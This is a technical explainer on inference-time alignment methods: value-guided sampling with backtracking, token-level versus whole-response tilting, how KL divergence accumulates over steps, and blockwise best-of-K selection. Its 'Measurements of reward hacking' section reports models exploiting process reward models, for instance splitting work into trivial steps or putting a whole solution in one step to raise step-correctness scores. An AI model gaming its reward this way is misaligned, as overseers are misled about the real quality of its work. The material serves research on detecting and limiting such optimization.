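Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and the target is the base model's distribution over strings of length H, conditional on the string containing no *c*. A string of h letters without a *c* has a lookahead value of (2/3)^{H−h}, the chance that none of the remaining letters is a *c*. Suppose the learned score equals this value, but is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the string so far ends in *a*.

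A token-level sampler then picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. At ε = 0.05 this is 51.2%, which hardly matters for one letter. The table shows how the error grows with length. Its last column gives the largest difference, over all events, between the sampler's probability and the target's.

| Length | Average number of *a*'s, target | Average number of *a*'s, sampler | Standard deviation | Distance from target |
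|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 50 | 51.2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 512.2 | 15.8 | 0.30 |

The surplus of *a*'s grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at least a constant times ε√H, until it levels off near its maximum of 1. The error therefore becomes serious at a length on the order of 1/ε², or 400 letters here, though the proof doesn't specify the constant needed for a more precise estimate. In the calculation above, the distance is about a fifth of ε√H, so it is 0.19 at 400 letters and reaches 0.5 at about 3,000.

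### A score that arrives one step late

The second example uses the random bits from earlier, where the reward is the fraction of ones and the whole-response tilt makes each bit a one 73% of the time. Here, the score of each text is the correct lookahead value of that text without its last bit. Both candidates for the next bit get the same score, so the sampler picks between them evenly and reproduces the base model. The sampler's average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the whole-response tilt, even though every score is within a factor of two of the correct value.

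The late score gives useful information about the previous bit, but a left-to-right sampler can no longer change that bit. Such delays are plausible in real text. For example, an algebra mistake may become obvious only on the next line. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the common observation that complete segments are easier to score than incomplete ones.

### A random walk that can step back

Their remedy is VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats all possible texts as a tree. The empty text is the root, each text branches into its one-token extensions, and the complete responses are the leaves. VGB moves through this tree at random. If V̂ is the learned score, the possible moves from a text have these weights:

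- adding the token v: π_ref(v | text) · V̂(text followed by v)
- deleting the last token: V̂(text)

The algorithm picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. (In the version the paper analyses, it also stays where it is half of the time, which ensures that the walk converges.) Without the deletion move, the algorithm would be ordinary token-level sampling.

With the late score, the total weight of adding a bit is the true value of the current text, and the weight of deleting the last bit is the true value of the text without it. The walk moves forward 59% of the time if the last bit is a one and 35% of the time if it is a zero, and otherwise deletes that bit. The late score therefore helps remove bad bits, even though it doesn't help choose which bit to add.

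Multiplying all the weights at a text by the base model's probability of that text doesn't change the choice between moves. The connection between a text and its one-token extension then has the same weight in both directions, the extension's base probability times its score. A random walk on such a network eventually spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's connections. A complete response has only one connection, to the text one token shorter. If the final score is exactly exp(r/β), that connection has weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so the complete responses appear in the proportions of the whole-response tilt. The intermediate scores affect only how quickly the walk approaches these proportions and how often it is at a complete response.

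Resampling in sequential Monte Carlo can permanently remove a good beginning, but VGB can always return to the empty text and start again.

The walk is slow even with perfect scores. Adding and deleting then have equal total weight, so the walk drifts back and forth and needs about H² moves to get through H tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ moves are enough, up to constants and logarithms. Even scores that are wrong by a factor of two therefore do not distort the result, although they multiply this bound by 16. After that many moves, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Repeating the walk until it ends at a complete response brings the total to about H³ moves. Longer pauses at complete responses can reduce this to H².

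Drawing whole responses until one is acceptable can be far slower. In the example with letters, this takes an average of (3/2)^H attempts, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ at 100 letters. But even H² moves is a million for a response of 1,000 tokens. Dividing the response into 20 reasoning steps and moving one step at a time would reduce this to about 400 moves, although each move would require sampling and scoring whole steps.

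### When only the average error is small

A learned score is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the truth for every possible text. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which requires only that V̂/V and V/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over texts of each length from the target distribution. This result does not require exact final rewards, but VGB takes about H⁵ moves and the guarantee is much weaker. Except for a set of responses with total probability δ under the target, VGB makes each response at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times less likely than the target does. With H = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 53,000. The guarantee rules out losses of probability that grow exponentially with length, but the output distribution can still be far from the target.

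The average must be over the target's texts, whereas people usually train scores on texts from the base model. Suppose the base model writes H random bits, and half of the target's probability is on one response, which consists of H/2 zeros followed by a secret pattern. A score can be right about the zeros but contain no information about the pattern. Its average error under the base model is only about 2^{−H/2}, or one in a million when H = 40, because the base model almost never writes that many zeros. Yet a sampler that relies on this score can find the pattern only by luck. Tilting leads the sampler to texts that were rare in training, where a low training error is no evidence that the score is right.

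### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained small neural networks to score strings of 5 to 10 letters in the *a*, *b*, *c* task. VGB's output was closer to the target than the token-level rule's, especially for longer strings. The number of moves VGB made grew roughly with the square of the string length when the networks had plenty of training data, but possibly faster when data was scarce.

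In the parity task, training produces a score that reflects mistakes late. A string consists of 8 to 10 blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block shows whether the number of ones before it in the block is odd, and a string is correct if all these last bits are zero. The second-to-last bit decides whether a block will be correct, but networks are slow to learn parity, so for much of training the score reflects a mistake only after the parity bit has appeared. The token-level rule then has an even chance of getting each block right, and about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten blocks right. VGB found correct strings faster, and its lead grew with the number of blocks.

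In the bracket task, a small language model completes sequences of round and square brackets that must match. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, so it is poor at continuing a prefix of round ones. Each method completed one such prefix 3,000 times, and the table shows the results. A step is one move for VGB and one generated token for the other methods, including tokens in rejected candidates.

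| Method | Steps per response | Correct (%) | Different correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Token-level rule | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

Choosing the best of eight candidates at each token gives the most correct responses but little variety, while VGB preserves variety. Backtracking can help here well before the end of the response. For a similar prefix, the token-level rule often made its first mistake within the first eight positions, and the average score fell soon afterwards. The momentum version of VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which saves most of the steps.

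If a program can check the finished response, however, repeating the token-level rule until it succeeds takes far less work, at about 29 steps per correct response against 420 for VGB. VGB is worth the extra steps here only if the distribution of responses matters. In a test on 12 prefixes, with exact final rewards for both methods, VGB matched the target distribution of opening-bracket positions more closely on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. VGB with momentum was no better than the token-level rule. Drawing from the base model until a response is correct produces exactly the target distribution, and took 604 steps on average against 416 for VGB. VGB therefore saves only about a third of the work at 17 tokens, although the saving should grow quickly on longer problems.

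In the last of the four tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B writes a test case for a short Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than the token-level rule did, with an error of 70 against 92 and standard errors of 8 and 7. The two were about equal in the types of objects and the number of different test cases. VGB also had higher accuracy when the score used the model's internal state averaged over all the tokens so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token.

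Another test needed no trained score. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it did in 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. The token-level rule, which bans tokens containing the letter, produced a story with the misspelling "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from the token-level rule across a wide range of settings for how readily VGB deletes tokens.

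These outputs are at most 50 tokens long, and the largest generator has half a billion parameters. The implementation stops at the first complete response, while the theorems assume a walk of fixed length. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut can bias the results.

### Consistent scores

Errors do not build up with length if the score of each text equals the base model's average of the scores one token later. Researchers call this property Bellman consistency. The true lookahead value has it, but the faulty score in the letter example does not. At ε = 0.05, the score after an *a* is 1.05 times the true value and the score after a *b* is exactly right, but in both cases the average score one letter later is 1.025 times the true value. The token-level sampler therefore acts on a difference between *a* and *b* that is absent from the later averages.

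A score can be consistent but still wrong. By repeated averaging, a consistent score of any text equals the base model's average of the final scores of its completions. It is therefore the exact lookahead value for a different reward, defined by those final scores, and the token-level rule samples exactly from the whole-response tilt by that reward. The only error is the difference between that reward and the true one on finished responses. If all the scores are within a factor κ of the true values, the distance from the target is at most √(2 log κ) for responses of any length. For κ = 1.05 this bound is 0.31, while the inconsistent score in the letter example reaches a distance of 0.78 at 10,000 letters.

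One way to get a consistent score is to train a second language model and, at each token, multiply the score so far by the ratio of that model's probability to the base model's. Token-level sampling with this score is the same as sampling from the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such implicit scores have seemed more effective for token-level guidance than separately trained ones, although they may be harder to learn. But a consistent score can still reflect a flawed reward. If the second model is trained on a reward that overvalues confident wording, its scores will also favour confident wording.

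### Random errors and exploitable errors

Two samplers equally far from the target can do very different amounts of harm. In the letter example, suppose a coin flip for each position decides in advance whether the score favours *a* or *b* there. The distance from the target at 1,000 letters is still 0.30, because swapping the two letters' names at some positions doesn't change the calculation. But the average number of *a*'s now typically differs from 500 by no more than one, instead of being 12 above it. Random errors change which strings appear without pushing them all in one direction. An error is exploitable if it depends on a feature that the generator can produce more of, such as a confident tone, because selection then increases that feature throughout the text.

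Selecting at every step makes this worse. Suppose a response has 20 steps, all candidates for a step are equally good, and each step's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten candidates at each step overestimates each step by 1.54 on average, and the whole response by about 31. Drawing ten complete responses and keeping the one with the highest total takes the same number of tokens but overestimates the total by only 1.54 × √20, or about 7. Step-level selection is wasted effort but harmless if the errors are pure noise, but if a feature that lowers quality causes them, it adds much more of that feature than selecting among complete responses does.

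Backtracking does not help when the final reward has the same flaw. In the three-response example from the beginning, exact sampling at β = 0.005 returns the poor response 69% of the time, and VGB would converge to the same result. A milder tilt does help, because an error of 0.1 in the reward changes a weight by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.5 but 7.4 at β = 0.05. VGB's running-time bound grows with the fourth power of this factor, so the same error multiplies the bound by about 2 at β = 0.5 and 3,000 at β = 0.05.

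### Measurements of reward hacking

Process reward models seem to have exploitable errors. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that their scores hardly change when the style changes, but that they are inconsistent at detecting corrupted logic, so fluent nonsense can score well. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) deliberately uses token-level guidance to find bad responses with high scores. The method takes likely next tokens from a deliberately misaligned model and picks among them for high reward, with a term that keeps the text fluent. The aim is to make the reward model more robust, but a decoder that uses the reward model to improve its answers performs much the same search.

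Reinforcement learning on step scores has produced cruder exploits. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models that earned part of their reward from the share of correct steps split simple operations into many trivial steps. Under another scheme without a penalty for this, they put the whole solution into one step, for a perfect share of one out of one. Guided decoding does not change the generator's weights, so it can select such tricks only if the base model already produces them sometimes.

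The more precise measurements concern selection among complete responses or single tokens, where errors have no earlier steps to build on. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy reward agree with the true reward except among the proxy's highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were roughly 50 or more candidates.

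HedgeTune, a method for choosing the selection strength, needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. For soft best-of-n, it finds the temperature at which the two rewards have zero covariance among the responses selected at that temperature. Stronger selection raises average quality as long as higher-scoring responses in this group tend to be better, and lowers it once they tend to be worse. The covariance has to be measured on the selected responses because the two rewards can agree well over the base model's ordinary output but disagree among the highest-scoring responses.

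Wang and colleagues tested a tilt on multiple-choice science questions, using an artificial reward that favoured the wrong answer at a chosen rate. Each answer was a single token, so token-level and whole-response tilting were identical. The base model was right 63.4% of the time. The researchers set the weights using 200 questions with known answers. When the reward favoured the right answer no more than about 40% of the time, which is close to guessing on these questions, the best non-negative weight was zero, meaning no tilt.

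They also used calibrated weights to choose among up to 200 complete answers to GSM8K problems, scoring each answer by its average log-probability under four small models. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the answers, accuracy rose from 44.1% for a single answer to 66.0%, compared with 63.2% for the best version of best-of-n, which takes the highest-scoring answer. With the stronger Phi-3.5-mini, calibration did not improve on best-of-n (84.3% versus 84.5%).

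## How much optimization do many mild steps add up to?

Selecting at every step makes errors in the scores build up, as the example with 20 reasoning steps showed. Optimization builds up in the same way, even when the scores are right. Selection that barely changes each step can, after a hundred steps, lead to runs that the base model would almost never produce. We can measure how far such a process has moved from the base model by adding the KL divergences of the steps or multiplying their density ratios.

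### Adding divergences and multiplying ratios

*Shifted Composition III* (2024), a paper on the mathematics of sampling, includes the chain rule for KL divergence. For a run of T steps, the rule is

KL(π‖π_ref) = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T,

where D_t is the average divergence between the tilted and the base probabilities for step t. The average is over the beginnings that the tilted process produces. If no step's divergence exceeds ε after any beginning, the total is therefore at most T · ε.

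The average should be taken over the beginnings that the tilted process produces. In the earlier example with the tokens *a* and *b*, the first token of the whole-response tilt contributes 0.08 nats. The second token contributes 1.58 nats after *a* and nothing after *b*, and the tilted process begins with *a* 70% of the time. The total is 0.08 + 0.70 × 1.58 = 1.19 nats, which matches the earlier table. Averaging over the base model's beginnings would give only 0.87 nats, because the base model begins with *a* half of the time. Measuring each step's divergence on ordinary transcripts can therefore give too low a total, since a tilt often favors the beginnings after which it changes the probabilities most.

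Under both models, the probability of a run is the product of its step probabilities. The run's density ratio is therefore the product of its steps' ratios, without any averaging. If each step can become at most c times as likely, a run of T steps can become at most c^T times as likely.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat the two rules as cases of one. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures with a parameter called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Divergences of every order add up over independent steps, and they never decrease as the order rises, so the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the largest ratio. The KL divergence describes a typical run, while the largest ratio describes the most extreme one, on which worst-case guarantees such as the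 quantilizer's depend.

### A hundred choices between two candidates

Suppose a run has 100 independent steps, and each candidate step's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The run's total score is the sum of its step scores. At every step, the sampler draws two candidates from the base model and keeps the one with the higher score.

Each choice is mild: the better of two candidates beats a third only two thirds of the time, and its average score is 1/√π = 0.564, which 29% of unselected steps exceed. The best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a divergence of ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, commonly believed to be exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact here because two normally distributed scores never tie.

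Over the whole run, the divergence is 100 × (ln 2 − 1/2) = 19.3 nats, and the average total score is 56.4. Without selection, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, because the variances of the 100 steps add up to 100. Selection raises the average total by 5.6 standard deviations, to a level that only about one in 120 million unselected runs reaches. As with the surplus of *a*'s in the letter example, the average grows faster than the random variation as the run gets longer.

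The table repeats the calculation for other lengths. Its last column shows how many complete runs one would have to sample, keeping only the best, to reach the same divergence.

| Steps | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in total (standard deviations) | Unselected runs that reach this level | Complete runs for the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1 in 3.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 in 27 | 18 |
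| 100 | 19.3 | 5.6 | 1 in 120 million | 660 million |
| 1,000 | 193 | 17.8 | 1 in 6 × 10⁷⁰ | 2 × 10⁸⁴ |

Runs differ in how much more likely best-of-n makes them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences of best-of-n, and at order infinity the bound is log n. With n = 2, no step can become more than twice as likely, but a run of 100 steps can become up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. A typical run stays far below this limit. Its log density ratio averages 19.3 with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of runs become between 1.6 million and 36 billion times as likely.

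A log density ratio also measures evidence. An observer who knows the selection rule gains, on average, 0.19 nats of evidence per step that someone is selecting. After about 16 steps, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1. A single step provides almost no evidence, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that their trained agent's separate actions looked nearly ordinary but its complete runs did not.

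### The same 200 candidates, used differently

Choosing the better of two candidates at each of 100 steps requires generating 200 steps. Generating two complete 100-step runs and picking the better one requires the same number, but achieves very little optimization.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in total (standard deviations) | Steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 complete runs | 0.19 | 0.56 | 200 |
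| Better of 2 at every step | 19.3 | 5.6 | 200 |
| Best of 70 million complete runs | 17.0 | 5.6 | 7 billion |
| Best of 660 million complete runs | 19.3 | 6.0 | 66 billion |

Step selection is so effective with 200 candidates because it can combine them. Two candidates at each of 100 steps make 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, and since the steps are independent, keeping the better candidate at each step produces the best of these runs. Because the runs share steps, picking the best of them is a much weaker selection than picking the best of 2¹⁰⁰ separate runs. Beirami and colleagues point out that, in general, selecting block by block in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete responses.

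Picking the best of several whole runs improves slowly as the number of runs grows, because high total scores are rare. Yu and colleagues use the classical result that the highest of N independent standard normal scores averages at most √(2 log N), and is close to that bound when N is large. Squaring the number of runs therefore raises the bound by only 41%.

For a given divergence, though, step selection raises the score less than selection among whole runs. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations produces a divergence of δ²/2 nats, so an exact tilt with 19.3 nats would raise the total by 6.2 standard deviations. Picking the best of 660 million runs comes closer to this than choosing between two candidates at every step, but step selection takes less computation.

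### Converting the strength of a tilt

With exact tilts, the choice between steps and whole runs would make no difference in this example. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows this for a model with m independent symbols, which can stand for tokens or steps. The reward of a block is the average of its symbols' rewards, each between 0 and 1. Tilting the block at temperature β multiplies its probability by

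exp([r(x₁) + … + r(x_m)]/(mβ)),

which is a product of one factor, exp(r(x_i)/(mβ)), for each symbol. The block tilt is therefore identical to a separate tilt of every symbol at the temperature β′ = mβ. As the temperature varies, both kinds of tilt trace the same curve of reward against KL divergence.

The factor m is there only because the reward is an average. If the reward is a sum, the same temperature applies to symbols and blocks. One therefore cannot tell how strong a tilt is from β alone, and this matters most when the length changes. In the example of random bits from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reward is the fraction of ones. With 100 bits and β = 0.01, the temperature for each bit is 1, each bit is a one 73% of the time, and the total divergence is 11.1 nats. There are several ways to extend this to 1,000 bits:

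| Rule for 1,000 bits | Temperature for each bit | Probability of a one | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep β at 0.01 | 10 | 52.5% | 1.2 |
| Set β to 1/length | 1 | 73% | 111 |
| Keep the total divergence fixed | 3.3 | 57% | 11.1 |

Rohatgi and colleagues use the second rule, which has the same effect as using a summed reward with a fixed temperature of 1. Under this rule, total optimization grows in proportion to response length, while under the first rule it shrinks as responses get longer. To keep total optimization fixed, the temperature for each bit must rise roughly with the square root of the length.

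The equivalence no longer holds when we use sampling instead of exact tilts. Suppose we want to raise the fraction of ones from 50% to 70% with best-of-n. Choosing between two candidates for each bit is more than enough at any length, since it produces 75% ones. If we choose between whole blocks of m bits, a bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* implies that we need at least about exp(2m × 0.2²) candidate blocks for a reasonable chance of success. This is about 3,000 candidates for 100-bit blocks and 5 × 10³⁴ for 1,000-bit blocks. Long blocks all have nearly the same fraction of ones, so choosing between them changes that fraction very little.

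The paper reaches a similar conclusion for soft best-of-n, but its proof contains a mistake. Let C be the standard deviation of the symbol's tilting factor divided by its mean. The proof replaces (1 + C²)^m − 1 by C^{2m}. For mild tilts, C is below 1, so the mistaken expression would make the required number of samples fall as blocks get longer. With the correct expression, the number of samples that the bound guarantees to be enough grows by a factor of about 1 + C² with each additional symbol, so the conclusion still holds. For 100 bits with a temperature of 1 for each bit, C² is 0.21. By this bound, about 2.4 billion blocks are enough to get within 0.1 nats of the exact tilt, compared with about 210 candidates for each bit when selecting bit by bit.

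### Expensive sampling as a brake

The coverage coefficients of Rohatgi and colleagues measure the same gap for any target. The action-level coefficient is the largest density ratio of a single step, and the sequence-level coefficient is the largest density ratio of a complete response. In the example with normal scores, they are 2 and 10³⁰. A sampler that can only accept or reject complete runs would need an average of 10³⁰ attempts to draw exactly from the distribution that 200 candidate steps produce.

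Cleverer ways of using complete responses do not generally avoid the need for many samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers all methods that draw complete responses from the base model and score them. For any M of at least 2, the paper constructs a case in which the target makes no response more than M times as likely as the base model does, but any such method needs roughly M samples to get close to the target's reward, even if the reward is exactly right. This is a worst-case result, so some targets with a large M may be easier to match.

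Whole-response best-of-n is therefore mild partly because sampling takes so much compute. With 1,000 candidates its divergence cannot exceed 5.9 nats, and with a million it cannot exceed 12.8. Each further nat multiplies the number of candidates by about 2.7, so people run out of money long before they reach 100 nats, whether or not they intended to be cautious. With a choice between two candidates at every step, each further nat takes about ten more candidate steps. Compute then grows in proportion to the divergence instead of exponentially, so it no longer keeps the optimization mild.

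In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, best-of-512 was strong enough to lower accuracy. Its divergence is at most 5.2 nats, and 27 choices between two candidates add up to the same figure. Someone who would never generate 512 complete answers per question could easily make 27 such choices. Accuracy would not necessarily fall after 27 steps, though, because the harm depends on which errors the scores contain.

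*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a measured case. The experiment used 1,024 prompts from a dataset of conversations and responses of 256 tokens. One method picked the best of 4 continuations every 16 tokens, and the other picked the best of 16 complete responses. The first method got a higher reward on whichever objective was doing worst, while generating a quarter as many tokens. The paper counts this as better performance for less computation, which it is. But Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of block-by-block selection is at most the average number of blocks times the best-of-n formula. This allows up to 10.2 nats for the first method, compared with 1.8 for the second. The method that took less computation may therefore also have optimized several times harder. (The next question, how long the blocks should be, involves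 more than this count.)

### When steps depend on each other

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* acknowledges that a language model's tokens are not independent and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive. The chain rule still holds without independence or additivity, but the other figures in the 100-step example can change a lot.

Many steps offer no real choice. Once a programmer has written the start of a standard loop, the rest of the line is nearly certain, so two candidates for it will usually be identical. If the candidates differ at only 20 of the 100 steps, the total divergence is 3.9 nats and the score rises by 2.5 standard deviations, a level that one in 170 runs reaches without selection. Picking the best of 128 complete runs gives the same divergence. The amount of optimization depends on the number of real choices, which can be far smaller than the number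 of tokens.

A step's effects can also last. If half of each step's score carries over to the next step, the total rises by 112 points instead of 56. But the ordinary variation between runs also doubles, so the rise is still 5.6 standard deviations and the divergence is still 19.3 nats.

In other cases a gain now causes a loss later, for instance when an agent skips a check and then has to repair the damage. Suppose every point gained at one step leads to the loss of a point at the next. All the gains except the last then cancel, and the total rises by only 0.56 points, even though the divergence, which measures how much the behaviour has changed, is again 19.3 nats.

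The divergence summed over steps is only an upper limit on how far the final outcome has moved. *Shifted Composition III* notes in its account of the chain rule that the divergence of any one part of a process is at most that of the whole. For example, if an agent selects each step for politeness, its transcript can move many nats away from the base model while its edits to a file stay the same.

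### Rewards that saturate or cannot be split

Some rewards stop rising once the task is done. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one of which is better. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), no matter how many candidates, n, it draws. The usual formula for this divergence keeps growing with n.

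The same limit can apply to long runs. Suppose an agent needs a single success, each candidate step has a 10% chance of succeeding, and all candidates score the same after the first success. Choosing the better of two candidates at each step reduces the average wait from 10 steps to 5.3. The total divergence is 0.19 nats, about the same as for a single choice between two normally distributed scores, even if the run continues for another thousand steps.

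This only works if the later scores are exactly tied, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, not the size of the differences between their scores. If a reward model's scores still vary in the fourth decimal place after the task is done, best-of-two keeps choosing the higher-scoring candidate and adds 0.193 nats at every step. A tilt is much less sensitive to tiny differences. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, it adds σ²/(2β²) nats per step. If σ is 1% of β, a thousand steps of tilting add 0.05 nats, while a thousand steps of best-of-two add 193.

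Other rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, do not split into separate shares for each step. Step tilts that use exact lookahead values still combine into the whole-response tilt for any number of steps. In the strongest case, the tilt keeps only successful runs. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence of every order is then minus the logarithm of the base model's success rate. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats and no run becomes more than 100 times as likely, regardless of its length.

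Whether many steps add up to strong optimization therefore depends on the score used at each step. With lookahead values, a gain at one step leaves less to gain later, and the final reward limits the total. If each step can instead add new points to the score, the total has no such limit and the divergence keeps growing with the length of the run. The particle filter of Puri and colleagues is closer to this second case because it multiplies in the full score of the partial answer at every step.

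## What is gained and lost by selecting in blocks or reasoning steps?

Selecting in blocks or reasoning steps means generating several versions of the next stretch of text, keeping the best one, and continuing from there. It falls between selecting every token and selecting among finished responses. Longer stretches are easier to score but allow fewer selections for the same number of generated tokens.

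### Blockwise best-of-K

Mudgal and colleagues introduced this method, blockwise best-of-K, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The base model generates K continuations of M tokens each. For each one, a second model, the prefix scorer, estimates the average reward the base model would get by completing the response from there. The algorithm keeps the continuation with the highest estimate and repeats until the response ends.

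If M is at least the length of the response, this is ordinary best-of-K. If M is 1, the algorithm picks the best of K sampled tokens at every position. This resembles a token-level tilt, except that it always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random with exponential weights.

The base model generates K tokens for every token kept, whatever the block length. Longer blocks mean fewer selections, which lowers the upper bound on the total divergence. This bound is the number of blocks times (log K − (K − 1)/K), so for K = 4 each block adds at most 0.636 nats. The table shows the totals for a response of 1,000 tokens. Its last column gives the number of complete responses best-of-n would have to sample to have the same bound.

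| Block length M | Selections | Score calls | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible density ratio | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 400 | 63.6 | 10⁶⁰ | 10²⁸ |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 6.4 | 1 million | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |

Selecting in blocks also lets a chatbot start showing its response sooner. It can show each block as soon as it has chosen it, whereas a chatbot that selects among complete responses has to finish generating all of them before it can show anything.

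Mudgal and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. When the reward was response length, blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. This is plausible under the formula, since choosing among six candidates adds at most 0.96 nats per block, and about three blocks reach best-of-50's bound of 2.93. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection clearly beat token-level tilting and reinforcement learning, but it did not match whole-response best-of-K at the same divergence. The results were similar for summary quality. The likely reason is that helpfulness is harder to predict than length. Even on complete responses, the prefix scorers picked the response people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

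They also varied the block length, up to 32 tokens. Shorter blocks generally won fewer comparisons against the base model for the same divergence, which fits the earlier additive example, where selecting at every step gained less score per nat. However, they used the upper bound for the divergence instead of measuring it, and the bound is looser for short blocks. Suppose a block has only two possible continuations, with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Taking the best of four samples then adds 0.05 nats if the common continuation is better and 0.12 if the rare one is, far below the bound of 0.636. Ten tokens in the middle of a stock phrase have similarly few likely continuations, while two responses of 1,000 tokens are almost never identical. Some of the apparent disadvantage of short blocks may therefore come from the loose bound.

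Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, seem to find the opposite. Their decoder looks two short steps ahead, with two alternatives at each, and takes the first step of the highest-scoring path. Shorter steps won more comparisons against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. But they fixed the width and depth of the search and not the divergence, so shorter steps meant more selections. The reward model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training data for the decoder's scores, so the result shows that short steps raise the proxy reward but is weak evidence about quality. A wider search sometimes did worse even by this measure, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the token scores.

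### Where a block should end

A fixed-length block can end halfway through an equation, before there is anything to judge. A finished reasoning step usually makes a claim that is right or wrong, so it suits a process reward model better.

In practice, a step usually ends at a blank line, so the number of selections depends on layout. If a model writes the same reasoning in 30 short paragraphs instead of 10 longer ones, there are 30 selections instead of 10, and with K = 4 the bound rises from 6.4 to 19.1 nats. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that these steps are often too short to be worth checking. In more than half of cases, a process reward model's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two consecutive steps.

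Two papers from 2026 build on Karan and Du's sampler for the power distribution, using the model's uncertainty to find better places to cut drafts. Zhou and colleagues cut where the uncertainty, measured by entropy, jumps instead of at random positions. To test whether such jumps mark real decisions, they took one solution to each MATH500 problem and regenerated the rest of it 16 times from each of several positions. The number of different final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones. They also asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the solution could have taken a substantially different course at each cut, without telling it how the cut had been chosen. It judged that this was possible at 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts and 5.6% of the uniformly random ones on MATH500, and at 29.0% and 9.3% on HumanEval, so most entropy-based cuts still miss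 the decisions.

Their theorem shows that in an idealized tree of solutions, where all the alternatives are about equally good, the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions, not the number of tokens. Suppose a proof of 3,000 tokens contains ten decisions, and the first, the choice of method, comes at token 30. A uniformly random cut reopens that choice once in 100 revisions, while a cut at a random decision reopens it once in ten. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.1% to 78.3%. On HumanEval it made no significant difference (60.3% before and 58.7% after).

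*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) keeps fixed blocks of 192 tokens but revises a block only if the model was very uncertain at some point in it. On HumanEval, it left 56.7% of blocks unrevised. To revise a block, the sampler restarts shortly before an uncertain token, writes five new versions, and draws one according to its weight. It ran up to 12.6 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler in the same software. With the best of four uncertainty thresholds chosen for each combination of model and benchmark, it had the best or equal best accuracy in five of the nine. Over eight repetitions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was significantly more accurate than Karan and Du's sampler on MATH500, but the other two benchmarks showed no clear difference.

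Choosing the restart position at random within a block lowered scores only slightly on MATH500 and HumanEval, but by up to 5.1 points on GPQA. Guo and colleagues also compared restarting within the current block with restarting anywhere in the text so far. Restarting anywhere scored higher on GPQA (42.4% against 38.4%) and slightly lower on HumanEval (60.4% against 62.2%). They suggest that errors in scientific reasoning spread from block to block, while coding errors tend to stay local. If so, blockwise best-of-K is riskier for science questions, because it cannot revise a block after accepting it. Guo and colleagues also warn that uncertainty may be a poor guide in open-ended writing, where it often reflects freedom of style.

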